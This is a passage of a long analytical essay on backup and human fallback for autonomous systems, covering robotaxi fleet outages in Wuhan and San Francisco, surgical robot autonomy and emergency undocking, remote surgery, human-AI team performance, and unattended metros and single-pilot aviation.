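The cause remains uncertain. Police said only that they suspected a system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. On 3 April Cheng (2026), in *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan*, reported that the authorities were still investigating and that Apollo Go had made no formal statement. In July another article on ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), stated as fact, without giving a source, that the cars had lost their link to the cloud and had automatically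 stopped where they were as a result. Neither of the later ifeng articles cites an explanation from the company, so Baidu does not appear to have published a cause.

The lost-link account fits the evidence fairly well. Losing a shared connection explains why so many cars stopped on one evening and why some of the emergency calls failed too. Lu's car could still drive once somebody had responded, which suggests that its steering, brakes and sensors were working. But a faulty command from the central system could have had similar effects.

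If the account is right, the automatic stop worked as designed in every car. One car stopped in its lane may be tolerable when traffic can flow around it and a crew is on the way, but a hundred stopped cars can block the roads the crews need and overwhelm the people who answer calls. The safety case for a minimal risk condition therefore has to account for how many cars may enter it at the same time.

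Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April. China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits that month and later resumed in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. One of the first new permits, for trials in Shenzhen, went to a different company, Momenta. By 3 August, people in three of Wuhan's districts could order Apollo Go cars again. The one-evening fault interrupted Baidu's business in one of its most important cities for about four months and also held up its competitors.

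### Flat batteries and flooded streets

Fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 caused a traffic jam, which Waymo's electric cars made worse. Some apparently ran out of charge while standing in the jam and could no longer drive (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Waymo staff and the fire department took hours to reach the cars and clear them.

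A battery reserve that is ample on an ordinary evening can be too small in gridlock. A car with 8 kilowatt-hours left, whose computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts, can stand still for about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Gridlock drains all the trapped cars at the same time, keeps them from their chargers and delays the crews that could tow them. Waymo could reduce the risk by sending cars to events where gridlock is likely with fuller batteries, or by calling them back at a higher charge than usual.

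After the holiday, Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards on autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

Rain caused the next failure. On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck at flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later it paused again, this time ahead of a storm and unusually high tides, under an agreement that Mayor Lurie announced (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

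Suspending robotaxi service before an emergency is dependable because parked cars don't need helpers, a data link or a clear road. But it only works if someone sees the event coming, and blackouts and earthquakes happen without warning. Suspending service will also cause more hardship as people come to rely on robotaxis, since they may need a ride most during an emergency.

### Driving without a connection

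The most direct protection against a lost link is the car's ability to get out of the way without one. China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, may require this. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* reported that the draft submitted for approval in June required the car to respond reasonably with its own systems when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

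Accounts of the final text do not show whether this rule survived. The industry ministry's summary, carried in Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), mentions requirements for starting and carrying out minimal risk manoeuvres but does not mention lost connections. TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the published standard, so the standard may well include the rule.

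Even the draft's wording might allow what happened in Wuhan. If the press account is correct, the cars' own systems responded to the lost link by stopping the cars where they were. Whether that is "reasonable" on a ring road depends on how inspectors interpret the word. Zhu suggests more specifically that the cars should have been able to pull over to the roadside.

In Smith's view, a car is arguably only at Level 3 if it waits for a helper in a live lane where a human driver would not wait. By that standard, some of the Waymos in the blackout would fall short of Level 4, even though their software could cross a junction whose traffic lights were out.

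### Making the layers less alike

A second data link protects a fleet only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Two mobile networks may use the same masts or lose power in the same blackout, whereas a satellite link would probably survive. Remote helpers need similar separation. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules to ensure backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Two centres with separate power and networks would help, but a fault in the software that passes questions to them would still make both useless.

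The driving software is harder to diversify. Robotaxis with the same software are likely to make the same judgement at a strange junction, whereas human drivers' judgements would vary slightly. A company could keep part of its fleet on the previous version for a few weeks after each update, so that a new bug would not affect every car, but mistakes that both versions share would still affect the whole fleet. Developing a second driving system from scratch would help more, but it would be enormously expensive, and Knight and Leveson's results suggest that the two systems would still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

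### Spare staff and drills

More staff would have helped in San Francisco. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the March hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to bring in many more workers during emergencies. Participants also discussed paying companies such as DoorDash, whose couriers are already on the streets, to attend to stalled cars. Shutting a door or waiting beside a car takes little training, but judging a dark junction over video takes more, so a reserve of remote helpers would have to practise regularly.

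Shanghai's rules for testing and demonstrating driverless cars, in force since 30 October 2026, require one remote safety officer per car by default and, with approval, at least one for every three cars, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). The operator must also send someone to a stranded car within 15 minutes. In the queue example, one officer for every three cars would mean 267 helpers for 800 cars, while 160 would be enough to prevent a lasting queue. On ordinary days most of them would have little to do. In an outage like the one the press described in Wuhan, 267 remote helpers would be no more use than 70, because none of them could reach the cars. The 15-minute rule would still help if the operator had enough crews and they could get through.

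Companies have little experience of such events. A fleet can drive hundreds of millions of miles and encounter only a few city-wide emergencies, each of which affects all its cars at once. The San Francisco blackout therefore counts as one test of how well the operation handles a surge, not 829. Showing that a fleet copes with at least nine in ten emergencies would take 29 successes in a row. At two emergencies a year, that would take more than 14 years, and the cars, software and staff would all have changed by then.

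Drills can provide some of the missing evidence sooner. Axios reported that Koopman wants Waymo to hold mock disasters at its test sites and invite city officials. He and Cummings would also require extra permits once a fleet passes a certain size, so that companies must show they can handle large-scale failures. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who has written with Smith on robotaxi emergencies, co-wrote a paper warning officials not to wait for an emergency to check whether companies can meet their obligations. The paper, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, was published two months before the blackout.

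The cheapest drill, which needs no cars, is to send a company's helpers a burst of artificial questions and measure how long the answers take. The company can do this at a quiet hour, with spare staff ready for real questions. On a closed site, it can also cut the data link to 50 cars at once and count how many leave the lane. City dispatchers could ring the emergency hotline during the same exercise to check whether staff still answer within California's 30-second limit.

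## Surgical robots and the surgeon as backup

Surgeons control most surgical robots throughout the operation. With the da Vinci, the dominant system, the surgeon sits at a console in the operating room, watches a magnified image from inside the patient and moves two hand controls. The robot's arms copy those movements with thin instruments that enter the body through short tubes. If the robot breaks down, the surgeon has been operating all along and knows how far the work has got, and so is much better placed to take over than a driver who has been looking at a phone in an automated car. This advantage shrinks as robots take on more of the operation.

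### Levels of surgical autonomy

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) uses five levels of autonomy to classify 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. The table's descriptions of the top two levels come from *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a medical review that uses the same scale.

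| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves only as the surgeon directs | 42 (86%) | da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for one task | 4 (8%) | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Plans a task for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 (6%) | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
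| 4, high autonomy | Performs a complete procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 | |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 | |

The other two Level 3 robots position biopsy needles in the prostate and harvest hair follicles for transplants. At this level the surgeon still reviews the robot's plan and also watches the cutting tool during bone milling. The surgeon's role at Level 3 is therefore closer to that of a driver at Level 2, who must supervise the car constantly.

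*Surgery 4.0* rates bone milling at Level 4, along with laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon fixes the eye in place and sets up lasers that then run a programmed sequence. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because a surgeon approves the plan and supervises in both accounts. These tasks are easier to automate because the bone or the eye stays in its planned position, while soft tissue shifts, bleeds and changes shape during an operation. Autonomous surgery "remains largely confined to academic research", according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026).

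### From a frozen robot to open surgery

A surgical robot that detects a fault it cannot correct goes into a safety state. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes recoverable faults, which staff can clear by restarting the system, from non-recoverable ones, which end the robot's part in the operation. After a non-recoverable fault, the team has to detach the robot from the patient (undocking). They can then finish by another technique (conversion), either keyhole surgery, using long hand-held instruments through small cuts, or open surgery, through a cut large enough for their hands. If the operation can wait, they can reschedule it instead.

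Restarting a surgical robot after a system error is often not enough. Alemzadeh and colleagues found 536 American reports of system errors from 2000 to 2013. Teams restarted the robot in 43% of these cases, switched to a non-robotic procedure in 62% and rescheduled the surgery in 25%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because some teams did more than one of these.

A team can also wait too long before using the next layer. In one heart or chest operation, an electronic part failed and caused a non-recoverable error. The surgeon chose to work the robot's camera by hand instead of converting. The operation became very long, the gas that held the working space open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute the outcome to the broken part, inadequate training and possibly the surgeon's decision.

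Undocking is harder than it sounds, because the robot's arms stand between the staff and the patient, and one of them may be holding a bleeding vessel shut. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked 52 people from 10 countries, mostly surgeons and their assistants, how to do it safely. When there is time for an orderly sequence, it runs roughly as follows:

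1. The surgeon announces the emergency and names any arm that is controlling bleeding. The team repeats aloud which arm must stay.
2. The team confirms that instruments for keyhole and open surgery are ready.
3. Bedside staff straighten the robot's instruments, release them from the tissue and withdraw them.
4. They detach the arms, but leave the one controlling the bleeding until somebody has another way to control it.
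5. Other staff move the robot's cart away once every arm is free.
6. The surgeon leaves the console, scrubs and joins the team at the table.

The panel voted on the individual steps, and Ryan and colleagues put them in order. If the bleeding is out of control or the patient's heart has stopped, the team removes the instruments immediately. A trained assistant may then open the abdomen and pack it to slow the bleeding before the surgeon arrives.

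Of the steps the panel approved, support was lowest (34 of 41 voters) for having the surgeon stop operating as soon as the decision to undock is made, even if the bleeding is not under control. The arm controlling the bleeding may be keeping the patient alive even when the robot can no longer operate, and all 40 who voted on the question agreed that this arm must stay in place until there is a replacement.

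The equipment can complicate the sequence. According to *Standardising robotic system setup*, another expert consensus, the cart will not drive away while any arm is attached to a tube, and this can be true even after the tube is out of the patient. Staff can open a stuck instrument with a hexagonal key and use a manual lever on the cart if the power fails. Neither tool needs electricity, so a power cut that stops the robot does not trap the patient underneath it.

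### Emergency undocking times

Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026), in *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, simulated cardiac arrests in working operating rooms, with a mannequin under the robot. Six teams each did the exercise three times. Undocking took an average of 21 seconds with a da Vinci and 41 seconds with the Hugo, a competing system. In routine operations, the same staff had taken 4.0 minutes with the da Vinci and 5.6 minutes with the Hugo.

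Chest compressions began after 48 seconds with the da Vinci and 43 seconds with the Hugo. The Hugo's longer undocking time did not delay them because in five of its nine exercises someone started compressions once the instruments were out of the body, while one or two arms were still attached. Hübler and colleagues nevertheless advise waiting for complete undocking, since staff can verify it more easily than they can check that no instrument remains inside.

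In *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019) used a model with a bleeding vessel to measure how long 21 surgeons and trainees took to open the abdomen. The table also includes two earlier studies that Hübler and colleagues cite.

| Exercise | Interval measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballas and colleagues | Recognising the emergency to opening the abdomen | 139 s | 89 s |
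| Hübler and colleagues | Cardiac arrest to chest compressions | 58 s | 32 s |
| Patki and colleagues | Emergency to chest compressions | 101 s | 48 s |
| Huser and colleagues | Emergency to chest compressions | 71 s | 25 s |

If a torn vessel loses half a litre of blood a minute, the 50 seconds saved in the first exercise amount to more than 400 millilitres of an adult's roughly five litres. The benefit is probably smaller for cardiac arrest. Hübler and colleagues cite survival of 17.1% when compressions start within two minutes and 14.7% when they start later, and all their teams started within two minutes even before training.

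Between the first round and the third, an unannounced exercise three to five months later, Hübler's teams cut the time before they started undocking from 19 seconds to 7, and they began compressions sooner after undocking. The undocking itself did not get faster, taking about 30 seconds in the first round and 33 in the third. Only a third of the teams switched on the room lights, which are off during robotic surgery, in the first round, but all of them did in the last exercise. Some of the improvement may come from repeating the same scenario, and a mannequin cannot reproduce the stress of a real arrest.

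Other exercises also suggest that coordination is the main difficulty. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes 20 simulated conversions to open surgery, over which teams cut the time needed by 55%. Of the errors, 70% involved steps done out of order, and half involved people or equipment getting in each other's way and a loss of sterility.

### Staff and instruments on standby

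Hübler's teams had six members: a surgeon, a surgical assistant, a sterile nurse, a second nurse who could move around the room, an anaesthetist and an anaesthetic nurse. The assistant at the table is especially important in an emergency because the surgeon at the console is not sterile. Most of the senior surgeons in Ballas's exercise said they would have ordered the incision earlier if the assistant had been a trainee surgeon. A less qualified assistant can therefore delay the incision even when the surgeon is only a few steps away.

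Ryan's panel wanted a hand-held keyhole instrument available to control bleeding, and wanted the tools for releasing the robot's instruments kept within reach. Some staff should prepare the instrument set for open surgery while others undock the robot. Staff should also have the surgeon's gown and gloves ready from the first attempt to control the bleeding, in case it fails.

Only 28 of the 52 panellists worked in units with a formal protocol for emergency undocking, although 35 had been through at least one such emergency. More than half the panel came from the United Kingdom, so the figures may not represent hospitals elsewhere.

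### How often robots fail during operations

Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed reports made to the FDA from 2000 to 2013. American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period. The reports described 10,624 events, including 8,061 that the reporters classed as malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. Surgical teams switched to non-robotic surgery in 7.3% of the events and restarted the robot in 3.1%.

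The 7.3% is a share of reported events, not of operations. It corresponds to 780 conversions, or about one in 2,200 operations. Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed series published by individual hospitals, in which robots malfunctioned in 3% of operations on average and teams converted for that reason in 0.9%, or about one in 110. The hospitals' malfunction rate is six times the rate in the FDA reports, and their conversion rate is about twenty times as high.

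The hospital figures are probably more accurate because they come from counts of both failures and operations. The FDA database includes only reported events. About 2% of the reports were voluntary, and manufacturers and distributors filed the rest. These companies have a duty to report faults, but they can miss one that a hospital never mentions. The number of operations came partly from the manufacturer's presentations to investors, which may have overstated it, making the failure rate look even lower.

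Changes in reporting can also look like changes in safety. Reports rose from an average of 550 per 100,000 operations between 2004 and 2011 to about 1,000 in 2013. The manufacturer had changed its reporting practices in 2012, and robotic surgery attracted critical press coverage in early 2013. Injuries and deaths per operation stayed roughly constant from 2007, which suggests that much of the increase came from extra reports of minor faults.

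The 144 reported deaths were not necessarily caused by the robots. Alemzadeh and colleagues read 86 of the death reports. Half listed the inherent risks of surgery as the cause, and nearly a third gave no usable explanation. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) still calls this analysis the most comprehensive source on adverse events, even though its data end in 2013.

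### Conversions that no repair would prevent

Newer hospital series are small, but they separate conversions caused by the machine from other conversions. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* (Abendstein, Prugger and colleagues, 2024) covers womb removals with the Senhance robot at two hospitals. *Comparison of short-term surgical outcomes using da Vinci S, Si and Xi* (Ojima, Nakamura and colleagues, 2021) reviews stomach cancer operations in Japan. *Implementation of a Robotic Surgical Program With the Dexter Robotic Surgery System* covers gallbladder removals.

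| Series | Operations | Conversions caused by the machine | Conversions for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abendstein and colleagues | 295 | 0 | 3, mostly difficult anatomy |
| Ojima and colleagues | 148 | 2 | 1, an injured vein |
| Dexter series | 59 | 0 | 2, difficult anatomy and an unexpected tumour |
| Total | 502 | 2 (0.4%) | 6 (1.2%) |

Two machine-related conversions are too few to show that robots have improved. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.05% to 1.4%, which includes the older figure of 0.9%. Malfunctions are still common. In Abendstein's series, the robot stopped the surgery in 10 operations according to the results table, or 12 according to the abstract, but the team evidently solved the problem each time without converting.

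The danger of conversion also depends on its cause. Unlike a torn vessel, a robot failure can leave the patient stable and the surgeon with time to think. In Ojima's series, the two patients whose robots failed lost 30 and 85 millilitres of blood, and the surgeons finished by keyhole surgery. The patient with the injured vein lost more than 2.5 litres and needed open surgery.

In these series, three-quarters of the conversions would have happened even if the robot had never broken down. More reliable hardware would not help when the arms have no room to reach an inflamed gallbladder. Similarly, a driverless car can enter a closed lane even when all its parts are working.

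### SRT-H and eight pig gallbladders

A robot that operates by itself needs some way to recover from its own mistakes. If an operation has 17 tasks and the robot completes each one 99% of the time, it will fail in about 16% of operations, because 0.99¹⁷ is 0.84. Kim, Chen and colleagues built a system that corrects its own mistakes as it works and tested it on the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal (*SRT-H*, 2025).

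SRT-H controls a da Vinci robot with two neural networks. Every three seconds, the high-level network uses the five most recent camera images to choose the next task, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also checks whether the robot has made a mistake. The low-level network receives the task, or a correction such as "move right arm to the right" if there was a mistake, and generates about two seconds of movement.

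The system learned from about 17 hours of recordings in which people operated on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. In some recordings, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then showed how to recover. The project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the robot using this training. In one video, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the high-level network redirects it to the correct one.

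The 17 tasks consist of grasping the gallbladder and clipping and cutting a duct and an artery. SRT-H completed all 17 on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, correcting itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. Kim and colleagues describe the trials as free of human intervention, but *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that people loaded new clips and changed the robot's tools, jobs a nurse would normally do. In a separate comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took 41% longer.

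*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* also reports that the high-level network was right 95% of the time about whether a correction was necessary, and chose the right correction 70% of the time. At 20 checks a minute, it would misjudge whether a correction was necessary about once a minute. The operations still succeeded, presumably because the robot could try again three seconds later. If its errors were independent, it would choose the wrong correction three times in a row in only 2.7% of cases (0.3³), but a confusing image may well cause the same error each time.

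Retrying works only while a mistake is reversible. The robot can open a gripper that has missed, but it cannot undo a cut through the wrong duct. Unlike the monitor in the Simplex design, the high-level network is not independent, because it and the low-level network share a camera. Blood on the lens could mislead the low-level network and hide the error from the high-level one. The robot coped when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, but the tissue was dead, so the dye did not keep flowing as blood can in a living patient.

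Eight successes in eight attempts are also weak evidence of reliability. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − q)⁸, which falls to 5% when q is 31%. The trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the robot fails less than 31% of the time on gallbladders like these. It would take about 330 successes in a row to show with the same confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.9% of operations, the average rate of machine-related conversion in the older hospital series.

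The self-corrections test the recovery mechanism slightly better. Six corrections in each of eight operations amount to about 48 demands on the mechanism without a final failure, so its probability of failure on demand is probably below about 6%. This estimate assumes that the demands were independent and that each mistake would otherwise have ruined the operation. All of these results come from organs on a bench, without breathing motion or bleeding.

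### Live animals in 2026

STAR, an earlier robot from the same research group, operated on a live pig in 2022. It followed a fixed plan on tissue that people had marked beforehand, according to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*. In work published in July 2026, surgeons in San Diego used humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live pigs, but people controlled every movement from a console, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*.

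In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues went further by letting learned software cut living tissue with an electrical instrument. They attached motion sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. From these, the software learned to grasp the appendix, lift it, approach with the second instrument and cut. It then controlled two robot arms operating on four other rabbits.

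| Rabbit | Time under software control | Who finished the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.2 s | The robot |
| 2 | 16.8 s | The robot |
| 3 | 14.7 s | The robot |
| 4 | None | The surgeon, by hand |

The surgeon took over completely in one of the four operations. One of the robot's arms had started in an awkward position, and a safety limit on its joints stopped the robot before the learned software could act. Yee and colleagues attribute the stop to the arm's controller rather than the software. That distinction is useful to engineers, but the operation needed a surgeon whichever part was at fault. All four animals survived the week of observation.

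The surgeon also helped in the three successful operations, by placing the instruments at the start and pressing a key to tell the software which phase came next. Yee and colleagues had built a program to recognise the phases from video, but its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. The key presses were a large contribution, because in earlier simulations the software's success rate had fallen from 81% to 25% when that kind of program supplied the phase. The surgeon could take back control at any moment but did not touch the instruments during the three runs.

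Several automatic safeguards applied during cutting. The electrical instrument could fire only after two consecutive requests from the software, with its jaws closed and an operator's safety switch on. The robot was also set to stop if an instrument's shaft moved more than 5 millimetres from its entry point, but the largest deviation under software control was 0.84 millimetres. These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but with one failure in four operations, the true failure rate could be as high as 75% at 95% confidence.

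### Remote surgery

A surgeon can also steer a robot from another building or another continent. In September 2001, Jacques Marescaux and colleagues in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, where other surgeons stood by. The average delay between a hand movement and its appearance on the screen was 155 milliseconds.

In 2014, Song Xu and colleagues had medical students practise on a simulator to find the longest workable delay. Delays of up to 200 milliseconds had little effect, and 300 was still suitable. At 400 to 500 the work became tiring, and above 800 it was almost impossible. At 50 millimetres a second, the speed limit of Yee's robot, an instrument travels 7.5 millimetres in 150 milliseconds and 15 in 300. Surgeons can compensate by moving slowly or pausing after each movement, but they may not have time to do this when a vessel is bleeding. A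 delay that is acceptable for careful dissection may therefore be too long in an emergency.

If the connection drops, the robot should hold still, as it does after a fault. A second, independent connection may restore control. If neither connection works, the local team has to undock the robot and finish the operation without it. The team can't wait for the link to return if the patient has an open artery, whereas a driverless car stopped on a wide shoulder can wait an hour.

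The local team therefore needs someone who can at least stop the bleeding and preferably finish the operation. Even without an emergency, the remote surgeon depends on people at the operating table. In *Reappraisal of telesurgery in the era of high‐speed, high‐bandwidth, secure communications*, 11 surgeons removed model gallbladders remotely, and an assistant had to hand over and collect the thread.

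This limits what remote surgery can do for places without surgeons. It can bring a specialist to a hospital that has a general surgeon, as Mehran Anvari's group did in Canada from 2003. Anvari, in Hamilton, performed 21 operations on patients in North Bay, about 400 kilometres away, with delays of around 140 milliseconds and no conversions to open surgery. A better connection would reduce the need for a surgeon on a ship or in a village clinic but not remove it, because Ryan and colleagues put conversions at about 1% of robotic operations, and a remote surgeon cannot perform an open operation by hand.

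### Taking over from a robot that operates by itself

Surgeons who convert from robotic surgery today have usually been operating until the robot fails. A surgeon who only supervises would have to take over an operation the robot had been performing. They would need to work out which structures it had clipped, whether it had clipped them correctly and where the blood was coming from. Driving studies suggest that understanding the situation takes much longer than reaching for the controls, and the robot also has to be undocked.

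The takeovers would also be concentrated in the hardest operations. Suppose an autonomous robot performs 900 easy operations and 100 hard ones a year at a hospital. If it needs rescuing in 0.5% of the easy operations and 10% of the hard ones, surgeons take over 4.5 times in easy operations and 10 times in hard ones. More than two-thirds of the takeovers then come from a tenth of the operations. The FDA reports show a similar pattern for existing robots, with conversions per operation about three times as common in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology, urology and general surgery.

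Supervisors would get little practice for these cases. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review of gallbladder surgery, already reports concern that training on robots reduces trainees' experience of keyhole surgery, while conversions to open surgery are becoming rarer. If surgeons also stopped steering the robot, they could lose practice at robotic, keyhole and open surgery. The colonoscopy studies do not establish how quickly experts lose skills this way.

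The hospital could give the hard operations to surgeons from the start. In the example, this would prevent 10 of the 14.5 takeovers and give the surgeons 100 demanding operations a year to keep them in practice. However, the hospital would have to recognise hard cases before surgery begins. The surgeons in the Dexter series discovered the liver tumour only during the operation, and no scan could have shown Ojima's team that a vein would tear.

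## Whether the human layer can be removed

Whether high-stakes autonomous systems need backup is a separate question from whether some of that backup must be human. The case for backup is strong, because nobody can test a single machine for long enough to show that it fails only once in a billion hours. But that argument applies equally whether the backup is a person, a relief valve or a computer. A person should be part of the backup only if they can do something the available machines can't do, or can't do as reliably.

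### What people add

People can sometimes deal with a failure that nobody planned for. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 burst over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The manufacturer had considered the loss of all three so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. An instructor travelling as a passenger helped the crew steer by running one wing engine harder than the other. They crash-landed at Sioux City, and 184 of the 296 people aboard survived.

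In 1995, a NASA team automated the crew's improvisation, landing a similar airliner, an MD-11, with software that steered by engine thrust alone. Software could therefore have done the job in 1989 if somebody had foreseen the need. The argument for keeping people is strongest where new kinds of problems keep appearing, and weaker for problems engineers already understand. Robotaxis still encounter new kinds, such as the police traffic break on Interstate 280.

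People also tend to fail for different reasons than software does. A tired driver may misread a row of cones, but a faulty update can make a thousand cars misread cones on the same morning. A person who fails one time in ten can be a better backup than a computer that fails one time in 100, if the computer's failures coincide with those of the main system. Remote helpers have less of this advantage because they see the road through the car's cameras, so glare on a lens can mislead both the helper and the software.

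Some fallbacks also require physical work that machines do not yet do, such as towing a stranded taxi out of a flooded street, or undocking a surgical robot and opening the patient's abdomen.

### When a person makes the result worse

People are slow, they lose vigilance and skill, and they make mistakes, as the helper did who cleared a Waymo to pass a school bus in Austin. They can also overrule a machine that is right. Suppose a machine gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share k of those errors, but also spoils a share w of the correct decisions. Reviewing every decision reduces errors only if

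e × k > (1 − e) × w

Take a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and spoils one correct decision in 200.

| Machine's errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | About 50 | About 60 |
| 10 | 9 | About 50 | About 51 |

The same reviewer improves the first machine's results but makes the second's five times worse. As machines get better, a reviewer who checks everything has to become extremely reluctant to intervene, and may then miss the errors that matter.

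*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved performance when the people were better than the AI, but reduced it when the AI was better.

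Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed up with a review of newer, generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons tested the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments.

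These results don't transfer directly to emergencies. In most of the experiments, people worked with an AI that was functioning normally, whereas a fallback acts when the machine has failed or is uncertain. If the second machine in the table refers only its 20 least certain decisions, half of which are wrong, the reviewer corrects nine of the ten errors and wrongly changes almost none of the correct decisions. In such cases the person often performs better than the machine, and the 2024 review found gains when this was true. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work, although Vaccaro and colleagues describe this as an association that needs to be tested in controlled experiments.

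The experiments are therefore evidence against having a person approve everything a good machine does, but much weaker evidence against having a person handle the cases the machine cannot. They don't show how well that person performs with only seconds to act and little recent practice.

### Lifts and metros without attendants

Most lifts had lost their attendants by the middle of the 20th century. Interlocks keep a lift from moving with its doors open, and brakes grip the guide rails if it falls. A human layer remains, but because a stopped lift is usually in a safe state, trapped passengers can press a button and wait for a technician, who can take an hour to arrive.

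Metros are a closer comparison because they carry crowds at speed. Trains have run without staff aboard since the early 1980s, first in Kobe and then in Lille, and many cities now have such lines. Their builders had to replace each part of the driver's job.

| Driver's job | Replacement on an unattended metro | Situation on an open road |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for people on the track | Tunnels, fences and platform doors keep them off; some lines have sensors that stop the train instead | Anyone can step into the road |
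| Keeping clear of other trains | Signalling locates every train and brakes it if necessary | Most vehicles belong to other people and report to nobody |
| Protecting a stopped train | Signalling holds the train behind | Approaching drivers have to notice the stopped car |
| Helping passengers | Cameras and intercoms connect them to a control room | Similar, through the car's screen or an app |
| Moving a failed train | Roving staff board it and drive by hand | A crew has to get through the traffic |

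The builders removed the driver partly by simplifying the surroundings. A city could do something similar with fenced lanes for robotaxis, but the robotaxis would then lose a car's main advantage, which is that it can go almost anywhere.

On 1 June 2019, an unattended train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line set off backwards from its terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and the control system did not detect the mismatch. A driver would probably have noticed at once that the train was moving the wrong way, although with only about 25 metres of track there was little time to brake. The operator put drivers back on the trains for nearly three months while it fixed the design. It could do this because it still had people who could drive them.

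### Airliners with fewer pilots

Airlines have reduced cockpit crews before. Many airliners of the 1960s carried a flight engineer, whose work later designs automated. Manufacturers have since proposed going below two pilots. In extended minimum crew operations, two pilots handle take-off and landing, but one flies alone in cruise while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies alone for the whole flight.

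The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German research institutes to study extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs) and single-pilot operations (SiPOs). Their work included a risk assessment, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). AIN (2025) reported the study's conclusion that equal safety with one pilot "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (AFM, 2025) lists incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking between pilots among the unresolved risks.

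Aviation doctors have long used a benchmark of a 1% chance a year that a pilot becomes incapacitated, or about one in a million per hour. To keep crashes from incapacitation alone below the limit of 10⁻⁹ an hour for catastrophic failures, whatever takes over from the pilot can fail no more than roughly once in 1,000 times. Engineers could test an automatic landing system to that standard with about 3,000 staged landings. Building a monitor that reliably detects a drowsy or confused pilot is harder, and replacing a colleague who notices a wrong altitude setting is harder still.

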